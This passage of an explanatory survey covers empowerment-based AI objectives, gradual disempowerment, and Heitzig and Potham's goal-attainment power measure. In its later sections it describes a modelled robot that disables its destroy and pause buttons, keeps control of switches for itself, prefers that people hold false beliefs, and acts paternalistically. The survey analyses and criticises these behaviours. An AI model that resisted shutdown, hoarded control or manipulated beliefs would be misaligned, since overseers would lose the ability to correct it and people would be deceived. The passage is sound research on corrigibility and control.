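The program's estimate of effective empowerment also differs from the definition. By definition, effective empowerment depends on how people actually behave, so a bystander who always takes the shortest path would often have almost none to lose, because their actions vary so little. The program avoids this problem by assuming that everyone, including the assistant, moves at random after the current state. It therefore measures the control a randomly moving bystander would have in the positions the assistant creates. It would miss an assistant that waited for the bystander to choose a direction and then blocked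 it.

This casts little doubt on the basic finding, since the hallway example requires only one box and an objective that leaves somebody out, but the percentages are much less reliable.

### Many small transfers of control

Yang and colleagues suggest that unintended losses like these could lead to gradual disempowerment. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed this idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* as an alternative to scenarios in which AI suddenly takes over. They argue that as AI replaces human labour and thinking, people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. Voting and consumer choice would have less effect, and people would lose the influence that comes from companies and governments needing their work.

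This can happen without any AI system seeking power. It isn't alarming when a company replaces some staff with a cheaper system, or when an official accepts a program's recommendation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI system is therefore not enough.

Assistants that each benefit their own user could still leave everyone with less control. In an invented example, fifty people work in an office, each with a scheduling assistant. Your assistant gives you 0.5 bits more control over your working day, and each of the other 49 takes away 0.02 bits by reserving rooms and times you might have wanted. If these losses add up, you lose 0.98 bits and end up 0.48 bits worse off, as does everyone else. A rule against large individual harms would allow all of these assistants, because each takes only 1/25 as much from any one colleague as it gives its user. The same weakness let an agent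 gain power in steps too small for an impact penalty to prevent.

The experiments in Disempower-Grid are only weak evidence for gradual disempowerment, because they involve one assistant and an immediate loss. Kulveit and colleagues' account also doesn't require some users to gain at others' expense, because people could lose influence to the systems they chose to use.

Another problem is that empowerment, measured for one person at a time, gives almost no weight to the kind of control that Kulveit and colleagues worry about losing. Suppose two parties are equally likely to win an election, and your vote has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding it. The mutual information between your vote and the winner is then less than a trillionth of a bit, so an assistant that maximised your empowerment would give up your vote for almost any convenience. Joint empowerment wouldn't help much, because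 adding up this figure for a hundred million voters gives less than 0.0001 bits. Yet the voters together choose the government, which counts as a whole bit even by this crude measure and matters far more than that.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that gradual disempowerment would proceed so smoothly. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, such as one loss of influence leading to another, and leave out feedback that counters it, such as people noticing what is happening, organising and resisting. People have often changed how a technology developed, and he expects AI to provoke serious social conflict before it quietly displaces everyone.

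The same objection applies to the simulated bystanders, who keep walking towards their goals however often somebody boxes them in. The objection is strongest for losses that people notice in daily life. The workers in the office would soon find that they couldn't book a room, and could agree on a rule for their assistants. People are less likely to resist when each person's loss is tiny and no single person has caused it, as when their votes slowly come to matter less.

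## Measuring human power by attainable goals, 2025 and 2026

The robot locked the doors and freed the useless switches because channel capacity doesn't distinguish control a person might want from control nobody would miss. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposed a measure that starts from goals instead. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), Heitzig and Potham derived a revised version from axioms, which are conditions they think a good measure should meet.

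A person's goal-attainment power is roughly the number of goals they could reach, expressed in bits. The robot has a list of goals that people might have, and never tries to work out what anyone actually wants. It estimates how well each person would do if they pursued each goal, and acts to keep these chances high for everyone, including people it doesn't directly serve.

### One person's power

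A goal is a set of states of the world, such as all the states in which the person is in the kitchen. The person's capability C(s, g) measures how well they would do from state s if they pursued goal g:

- C(s, g) = 1 if the goal already holds
- C(s, g) = γₕ × the average of C(s′, g) over possible next states s′, if it doesn't

If the episode ends before the goal holds, the capability is 0. The average depends on the robot's model of how the person would act while pursuing g, and on what the robot would do. With the discount factor γₕ at 0.99, the goal of reaching a kitchen three steps away has a capability of 0.97, or about 0.49 if there is an even chance that the kitchen is locked.

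The next level combines all the goals on the list into one person's power:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ, summed over the goals

A person who can reach any one of eight goals immediately and with certainty has 3 bits of power, the same as their channel capacity. The two measures differ when results are uncertain. The parameter ζ (zeta), the reliability preference, is above 1. With ζ at 2, a goal with a 50% chance of success counts as a quarter of a goal. Suppose a person can toss either of two coins, and each coin has its own pair of prizes, one for heads and one for tails. They have a 50% chance of getting whichever of the four prizes they want, so their power is log₂(4 × ¼), or 0 bits. Somebody who can choose between two prizes directly has 1 bit. Channel capacity is 1 bit in both cases, because the person's choice can always be inferred from the prize.

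The axioms determine most of this second formula. Under Heitzig and Potham's axioms, power depends only on how attainable the goals are, unreachable goals contribute nothing, and delaying every goal equally doesn't change which of two situations gives more power. Power must also add up across independent parts of life, which requires the logarithm. Under a further axiom, power rises when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, which requires ζ to be above 1 but doesn't determine how far above. They suggest 2, partly because the scale is then symmetrical. The axioms for capability allow several forms, and they chose the discounted probability because it was the simplest.

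### Everyone's power, now and later

The third level combines the power of different people:

P(s) = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I), summed over the people

Each person contributes a penalty that shrinks as their power grows. The inequality-aversion parameter ξ (xi) determines how much the weakest people count. Suppose four people have 1 bit each and ξ is 2. Each contributes a penalty of ¼, for a total of 1. If the robot takes away one person's last bit, that person's penalty rises to 1, so the total is above 1 however much power the other three gain. An assistant that maximised the sum of their empowerment would take the bit whenever the other three gained more than 1 bit between them.

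The protection weakens as the group grows. With ξ still at 2, the robot could take one person's last bit if this raised four others from 1 bit to 3 bits each. To rule out taking that bit for any gain to a million others who start with 1 bit each, ξ would have to be about 20. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that even their level of inequality aversion may seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

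The axioms also determine the form of this formula. One of them requires that adding an all-powerful person leave P unchanged, so adding anyone with limited power must lower it. With ξ at 2, one person with 1 bit gives a P of 2 bits, while four such people give 0. A robot that could influence how many people are born would therefore have a reason to prefer fewer. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics in very large settings, but their formulas assume a fixed set of people.

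The last level looks ahead:

L(s) = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣᵗ × 2^(−η × P(sₜ)))^ρ]

The sum is over present and future steps t, E is the average over possible futures, and γᵣ is the robot's discount factor. The parameter η (eta) makes the robot prefer a steady level of power. With η at 1 and no discounting, two steps at 2 bits have a total penalty of 0.5 (¼ each), while a step at 1 bit followed by one at 3 bits has a total penalty of 0.625. The parameter ρ (rho) similarly makes the robot dislike uncertainty.

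The axioms are less restrictive at this level. They allow a robot to dislike, be indifferent to or favour uneven power over time, and to take any of the same three attitudes to uncertainty. Heitzig and Potham chose aversion in both cases because they wanted the robot to have those incentives. The designer therefore has to choose two discount factors and four numbers that express how to trade reliability (ζ), equality (ξ), steadiness (η) and certainty (ρ) against other gains.

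### Maximising softly

The robot doesn't always take the action with the highest score. It chooses each action a with a probability proportional to

2^(βᵣ × Q(a))

where Q(a) is the long-term power that the robot expects after that action, in bits. With βᵣ at 5, an action that is 1 bit better than another is 32 times as likely. Heitzig and Potham call this soft maximisation. They give as a reason that their metrics "will almost certainly miss some subtle but potentially important aspects of 'power'", which a robot that maximised the score exactly might drive to undesirable levels.

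The protection this gives depends on how many actions the robot has. Suppose one action is best and a million others are each 3 bits worse. With βᵣ at 5, the best action is 32,768 times as likely as any particular bad one, but the robot still chooses a bad action about 97% of the time. A higher βᵣ would correct this, but it would also make the robot exploit errors in the measure more thoroughly.

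### Menus, confirmation and labelled buttons

Heitzig and Potham work out what such a robot would do in several small examples. In the first, it decides how many options to offer a person who sometimes picks the wrong one. A rationality parameter βₕ describes how reliably the person chooses. With βₕ at 3, the option they want is e³, or about 20, times as likely as any other particular option. The best number of options is

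(e^βₕ − 1) / (ζ − 1)

which is about 19 when βₕ is 3 and ζ is 2.

| Options offered | Chance of getting the one they want | Goal-attainment power (bits) | Channel capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 | 2.32 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 | 4.25 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 | 6.64 |

A robot that maximised capacity would offer as many options as possible, since capacity ignores the person's mistakes. The new measure improves on this because it peaks at a definite number of options. Heitzig and Potham describe the result as a menu that doesn't overwhelm people, but this may be too generous, since a person using it would end up with the wrong thing 47% of the time. A designer who wanted fewer mistakes could raise ζ to 10, which would make a menu of two options the best.

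In the second example, a person orders the robot to do either A or B, and makes a mistake 10% of the time, both when giving the order and when confirming it. If they fail to confirm, they start again. The robot first commits to a number of confirmations it will require before obeying. With γₕ at 0.99, the person's capability for the task they want is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for one confirmation and 0.958 if it asks for two. More questions prevent more mistakes but take longer, so the robot asks once, whereas a capacity maximiser has no reason to ask at all. In the 2025 paper the robot asked twice, because that version didn't discount the time taken by the final, successful round.

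This robot's objective counts only the person's power at the present step. Heitzig and Potham note that a robot whose objective also counted later power would ask more often, because the person keeps the choice between A and B until the robot acts. Delaying in this way is a milder form of the hoarding that critics of human empowerment complained about. But the robot can't put off obeying forever, because the person could then reach neither goal.

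In the third example, the robot can offer two labelled buttons and commit to doing A if the person presses one and B if they press the other. It can also leave the buttons unlabelled, or do A without waiting. The table assumes that the person reads the labels correctly and that ζ = 2.

| Robot's choice | Chance of A, if wanted | Chance of B, if wanted | Goal-attainment power (bits) | Channel capacity (bits) |
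|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled buttons | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Does A without waiting | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Unlabelled buttons | 50% | 50% | −1 | 1 |

Capacity is the same with and without labels, so a capacity maximiser has no reason to provide them. The new measure rewards the robot for making itself predictable. Heitzig and Potham also prove a more general version of this result. If a single, perfectly rational person is uncertain what the robot will do, the robot never does worse by committing to the policy it would have followed anyway.

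The same table shows a problem when people are less reliable. Suppose the person presses the right labelled button 70% of the time. Their power is log₂(2 × 0.7²), or about −0.03 bits, which is less than the 0 bits they have if the robot does A without asking. The robot would therefore tend to do A without asking, even though this cuts the person's chance of getting what they want from 70% to 50% if they are equally likely to want A or B. With ζ at 2, the preference for reliability makes one certain goal count for more than two uncertain ones whenever the person is right less than about 71% of the time. A robot with this objective could become paternalistic towards the people who most need help.

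### Pausing and destroying the robot

In the most important example for safety, a person can press one button to pause the robot and another to destroy it, and the robot can disable either button. For most parameter values, the robot disables the destroy button. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects people to use the buttons too often or considers its own help too valuable.

In a simulation by Heitzig and Potham, the person can reach 100 goals with the robot's help and 90 without it, and each working button adds another goal. With γᵣ at 0.99, the robot allows pausing if the chance that the person pauses it at any step is below about 1 in 11. Because destruction is permanent, the robot tolerates a much lower chance of it. If ξ and η are both 1 and the chance of a pause is 1%, the formulas in the proof imply that the robot leaves the destroy button working only if it expects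 the person to press it less than about once in 1,200 steps.

The robot becomes less likely to allow a pause as people come to depend on it. If it has a 1% chance of being paused and a 1% chance of being destroyed at each step, the same formulas have it disable both buttons once the person could reach fewer than about 49 of the 100 goals alone. The 2025 paper put this threshold at about one goal. If people gradually lose the ability to manage without AI, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, they would also become unable to pause it.

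The figures are uncertain because the 2026 proof describes these quantities as bits, but its arithmetic fits counts of goals, which the 2025 paper uses. If the quantities are in bits, a robot could be far less tolerant of interruption, and the most capable systems would allow the least. Suppose the robot's help adds 10 bits, so that the person can reach about 1,000 times as many goals, and a pause button adds 1 bit. With the other settings unchanged, the robot disables the pause button if the chance of a pause is above about 0.1%.

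Heitzig and Potham list corrigibility among the behaviours they expect, but they mainly mean that the robot asks for confirmation. Corrigibility usually means letting people correct, pause or switch off the AI, and this robot does that only while it calculates that doing so serves its objective. An AI that maximises human channel capacity has much the same incentive.

The robot would also restrict what people can do to themselves. Heitzig and Potham imagine a pill that puts a person into a permanent coma. The person can reach 100 goals while awake and one in a coma, and γᵣ is 0.99. The robot provides the pill only if the chance of the person taking it at any step is below about one in a million. Most people would approve of this if the decision were impulsive. But the calculation is the same for somebody who has thought about it for years, because the robot doesn't consider what the person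 wants.

### Gaining power and encouraging false beliefs

The measure doesn't include the robot's own power, so the robot may acquire a lot of it while helping. In another example from 2025, the robot opens a series of boxes of switches that each control some aspect of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half the switches in each box. The robot hands those over and keeps the rest, because handing over switches that people can't use would delay opening the next box. If each box holds ten switches and people can read four of the labels, after ten boxes people have 40 switches and the robot has 60. If a box opened only after somebody had flipped the switches with unreadable labels in the previous one, the robot would flip them without knowing what people would want those switches to do.

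The robot may also mislead people. Suppose two people each have one goal and can either cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each succeeds 75% of the time, and if both defect, each succeeds one time in six. If only one defects, the defector always succeeds and the cooperator succeeds a third of the time. When their beliefs about each other are correct, one cooperates and the other defects. But if each wrongly expects the other to defect, each expects to do better by cooperating, so both cooperate and each succeeds 75% of the time.

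With ζ at 2 and ξ at 1, the penalties total 10 when both people's beliefs are correct and about 3.6 when both are wrong. The robot therefore prefers both people to be wrong. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the better outcome "might justify" the manipulation. They also propose subtracting a term from the robot's reward when people's beliefs about each other differ from the robot's predictions. This would discourage lies about how others will behave, but somebody would have to choose the term's weight, and it wouldn't cover other lies.

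Their general defence is that the robot does these things only when doing so increases aggregate human power, so it isn't clear whether this behaviour is undesirable. For the switches, they add that a robot gaining power may not be a problem if people gain power too.

The defence works only if the measure and the robot's model of the world are both right, but an off switch matters most when one of them is wrong. A robot that overestimates how much it helps will also overestimate what people lose by pausing it, so it will resist a pause because of the same error that makes the pause necessary. Heitzig and Potham argue for soft maximisation because the measure almost certainly leaves out something important. If so, it is hard to trust the measure to value the off switch correctly. The robot's 60 switches are likewise harmless only while it keeps using them for people's benefit. In the example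 of the two people, the model leaves out everything that happens after they find out, such as a loss of trust in the robot.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a possible remedy, which is to make the robot assume that it might someday break down or start minimising human power. A robot that took this risk seriously would presumably have a reason to keep a working destroy button, but neither paper calculates how probable the robot would have to think its own corruption was before it kept one. Designers could also use the measure to limit a robot with some other task, by forbidding actions that reduce long-term human power. This resembles AUP, except that it protects people's abilities instead of the agent's.

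### From attainable goals to channel capacity

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, including Heitzig, connect the new measure to channel capacity through a third quantity, goal revelation, which they define as the mutual information between a person's goal and the sequence of states that follows. It measures how much an observer who doesn't know the goal could learn about it by watching what happens. If there are four equally likely goals and the outcome always shows which one the person had, goal revelation is 2 bits. It is zero if the person can't affect anything relevant to their goal.

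They prove that, for goals that exclude one another,

floor from attainable goals ≤ goal revelation ≤ information in the person's actual actions ≤ channel capacity

The floor is computed from goal-attainment power. If people usually reach their goals, an observer can guess the goal from what happened, and a standard result called Fano's inequality converts the observer's success rate into a minimum number of bits. The second step holds because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions. The third holds because capacity is a maximum over every way of acting, including the person's own. In these results, capacity covers the whole sequence of states, and the person can react to what they see.

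The floor rises with goal-attainment power, but goal-attainment power can be larger than capacity. The earlier example has three options, each of which succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise leads to one of the other two results. Its capacity is 0.66 bits. With ζ at 2 and no discounting, its goal-attainment power is log₂(3 × 0.8²), or about 0.94 bits, and the floor is 0.28 bits.

None of these steps works in reverse. Capacity can be high without revelation, as with the useless switches. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a scrambled interface to show that revelation can also be high when nobody gets what they want. A person wants one of two things, and a working interface delivers it 90% of the time. Otherwise, it fails without giving any clue to the goal. An observer therefore learns the goal 90% of the time, so revelation is 0.9 bits.

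Suppose somebody now swaps the two outcomes, so that 90% of the time the person gets the thing they didn't want, and they never get the thing they did want. An observer who knows about the swap can infer the goal as often as before.

| Interface | Goal revelation (bits) | Success rate | Floor from attainable goals (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.9 | 90% | 0.53 |
| Scrambled | 0.9 | 0% | 0 |

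An assistant that maximised revelation would be indifferent between the two interfaces. The example assumes the person keeps acting as before. Somebody who used the interface every day would soon learn to ask for the opposite, as with the rewired lamp switch. The failure therefore matters most for decisions people make only once or whose results they see much later.

These examples are deliberately extreme, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a simulated person could choose among eight actions, which led to five possible outcomes with random probabilities. Each outcome was a possible goal. Capacity averaged 0.585 bits, revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. This order held in all 50,000 states, as the theorem requires.

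Capacity and revelation agreed on the best of the 50 states in 57.8% of environments, and revelation and the floor agreed in 41.8%. Two unrelated measures would agree only 2% of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate the agreement when they compare it to a coin flip. Even when the measures disagreed, their choices were usually close. On average, the state with the highest floor had more revelation than about 96% of the states in its environment. The simulation favoured agreement because it contained no useless controls or scrambled outcomes. The results suggest that capacity is a reasonable guide to attainable goals when every outcome is something a person might want, which is not the case in the real world.

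Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also give a version of the floor that operators could estimate from records of a system in use. Suppose each person has one of ten goals, people succeed 80% of the time, and an average episode satisfies two of the ten goals. A randomly chosen goal would then be satisfied 20% of the time, and the difference between 80% and 20% means there are at least 1.2 bits of revelation. They recommend this estimate for monitoring whether users are losing power, but warn against training a system on it. However, operators can calculate it only if they know what each user was trying to do, and in that case the success rate is a more direct measure.

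### What the robot has to know

The robot needs a model of the world that predicts the results of everybody's actions, a list of people's possible goals, and a model of how people would behave if they had each goal. Heitzig and Potham take all three as given. They warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, leading to "wishful thinking". For example, a robot that believed people always understood its instructions would overestimate their power. Heitzig and Potham call for independent researchers to look for such failures.

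The list of goals is the most difficult of the three, because the measure counts goals without weighting them by importance. Suppose a robot can give a person control of either a thermostat with 100 settings or the front door. If the list has a separate goal for each temperature, the thermostat is worth 6.64 bits and the door, which lets the person be in or out, is worth 1 bit. If the list has only "warm" and "cool", the two are equal. Channel capacity had the same problem with the choice among breakfast cereals, except that the result depended on the sensors rather than the list of goals.

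Heitzig and Potham suggest basing the list on what language models have learned about human goals in general. This would probably exclude most useless controls, but the list would contain many judgements about what people may reasonably want. In an appendix, they consider avoiding the choice by making every state of the world a goal. Every pattern on the board of useless switches would then count as a goal, and the robot would lock the doors again. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot maximising this kind of power can exploit the choice of goals. They leave this problem to a companion paper.

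A designer could also let the robot learn which goals are likely and give those more weight. Heitzig and Potham describe this as a middle ground between their approach and assistance games, in which an AI starts out uncertain about what a person wants and learns it from their behaviour. Weighting goals this way would reduce the thermostat problem, but the robot would depend on inferring people's goals, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

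### Tests so far

In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham report one experiment with a trained agent. A locked door separated a simulated person from part of a small grid world. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go, and every open cell was a possible goal. In all five training runs, it fetched a key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. Heitzig and Potham set ζ to 2, ξ to 1, η to 1.1 and the final βᵣ to 5.

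The robot learned a fairly long sequence of helpful actions without any reward for the person's actual goal, so the measure can guide learning, at least on this scale. But opening the door also increases channel capacity, and Franzmeyer and colleagues had already trained helpers to hold a door open by maximising another agent's choices, so the experiment doesn't show that the new measure works better than the old one. It also had only one person and one map, with no pause button, no useless switches and nobody to deceive.

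The 2026 paper adds proofs and numerical calculations but no trained agents. Heitzig and Potham plan another paper on estimating the measure in worlds too large for exact calculation. They also consider it crucial to run tests with real people in large, safety-critical environments. Until somebody runs such tests, the predictions about menus, confirmations and off switches remain deductions from models with a handful of states.
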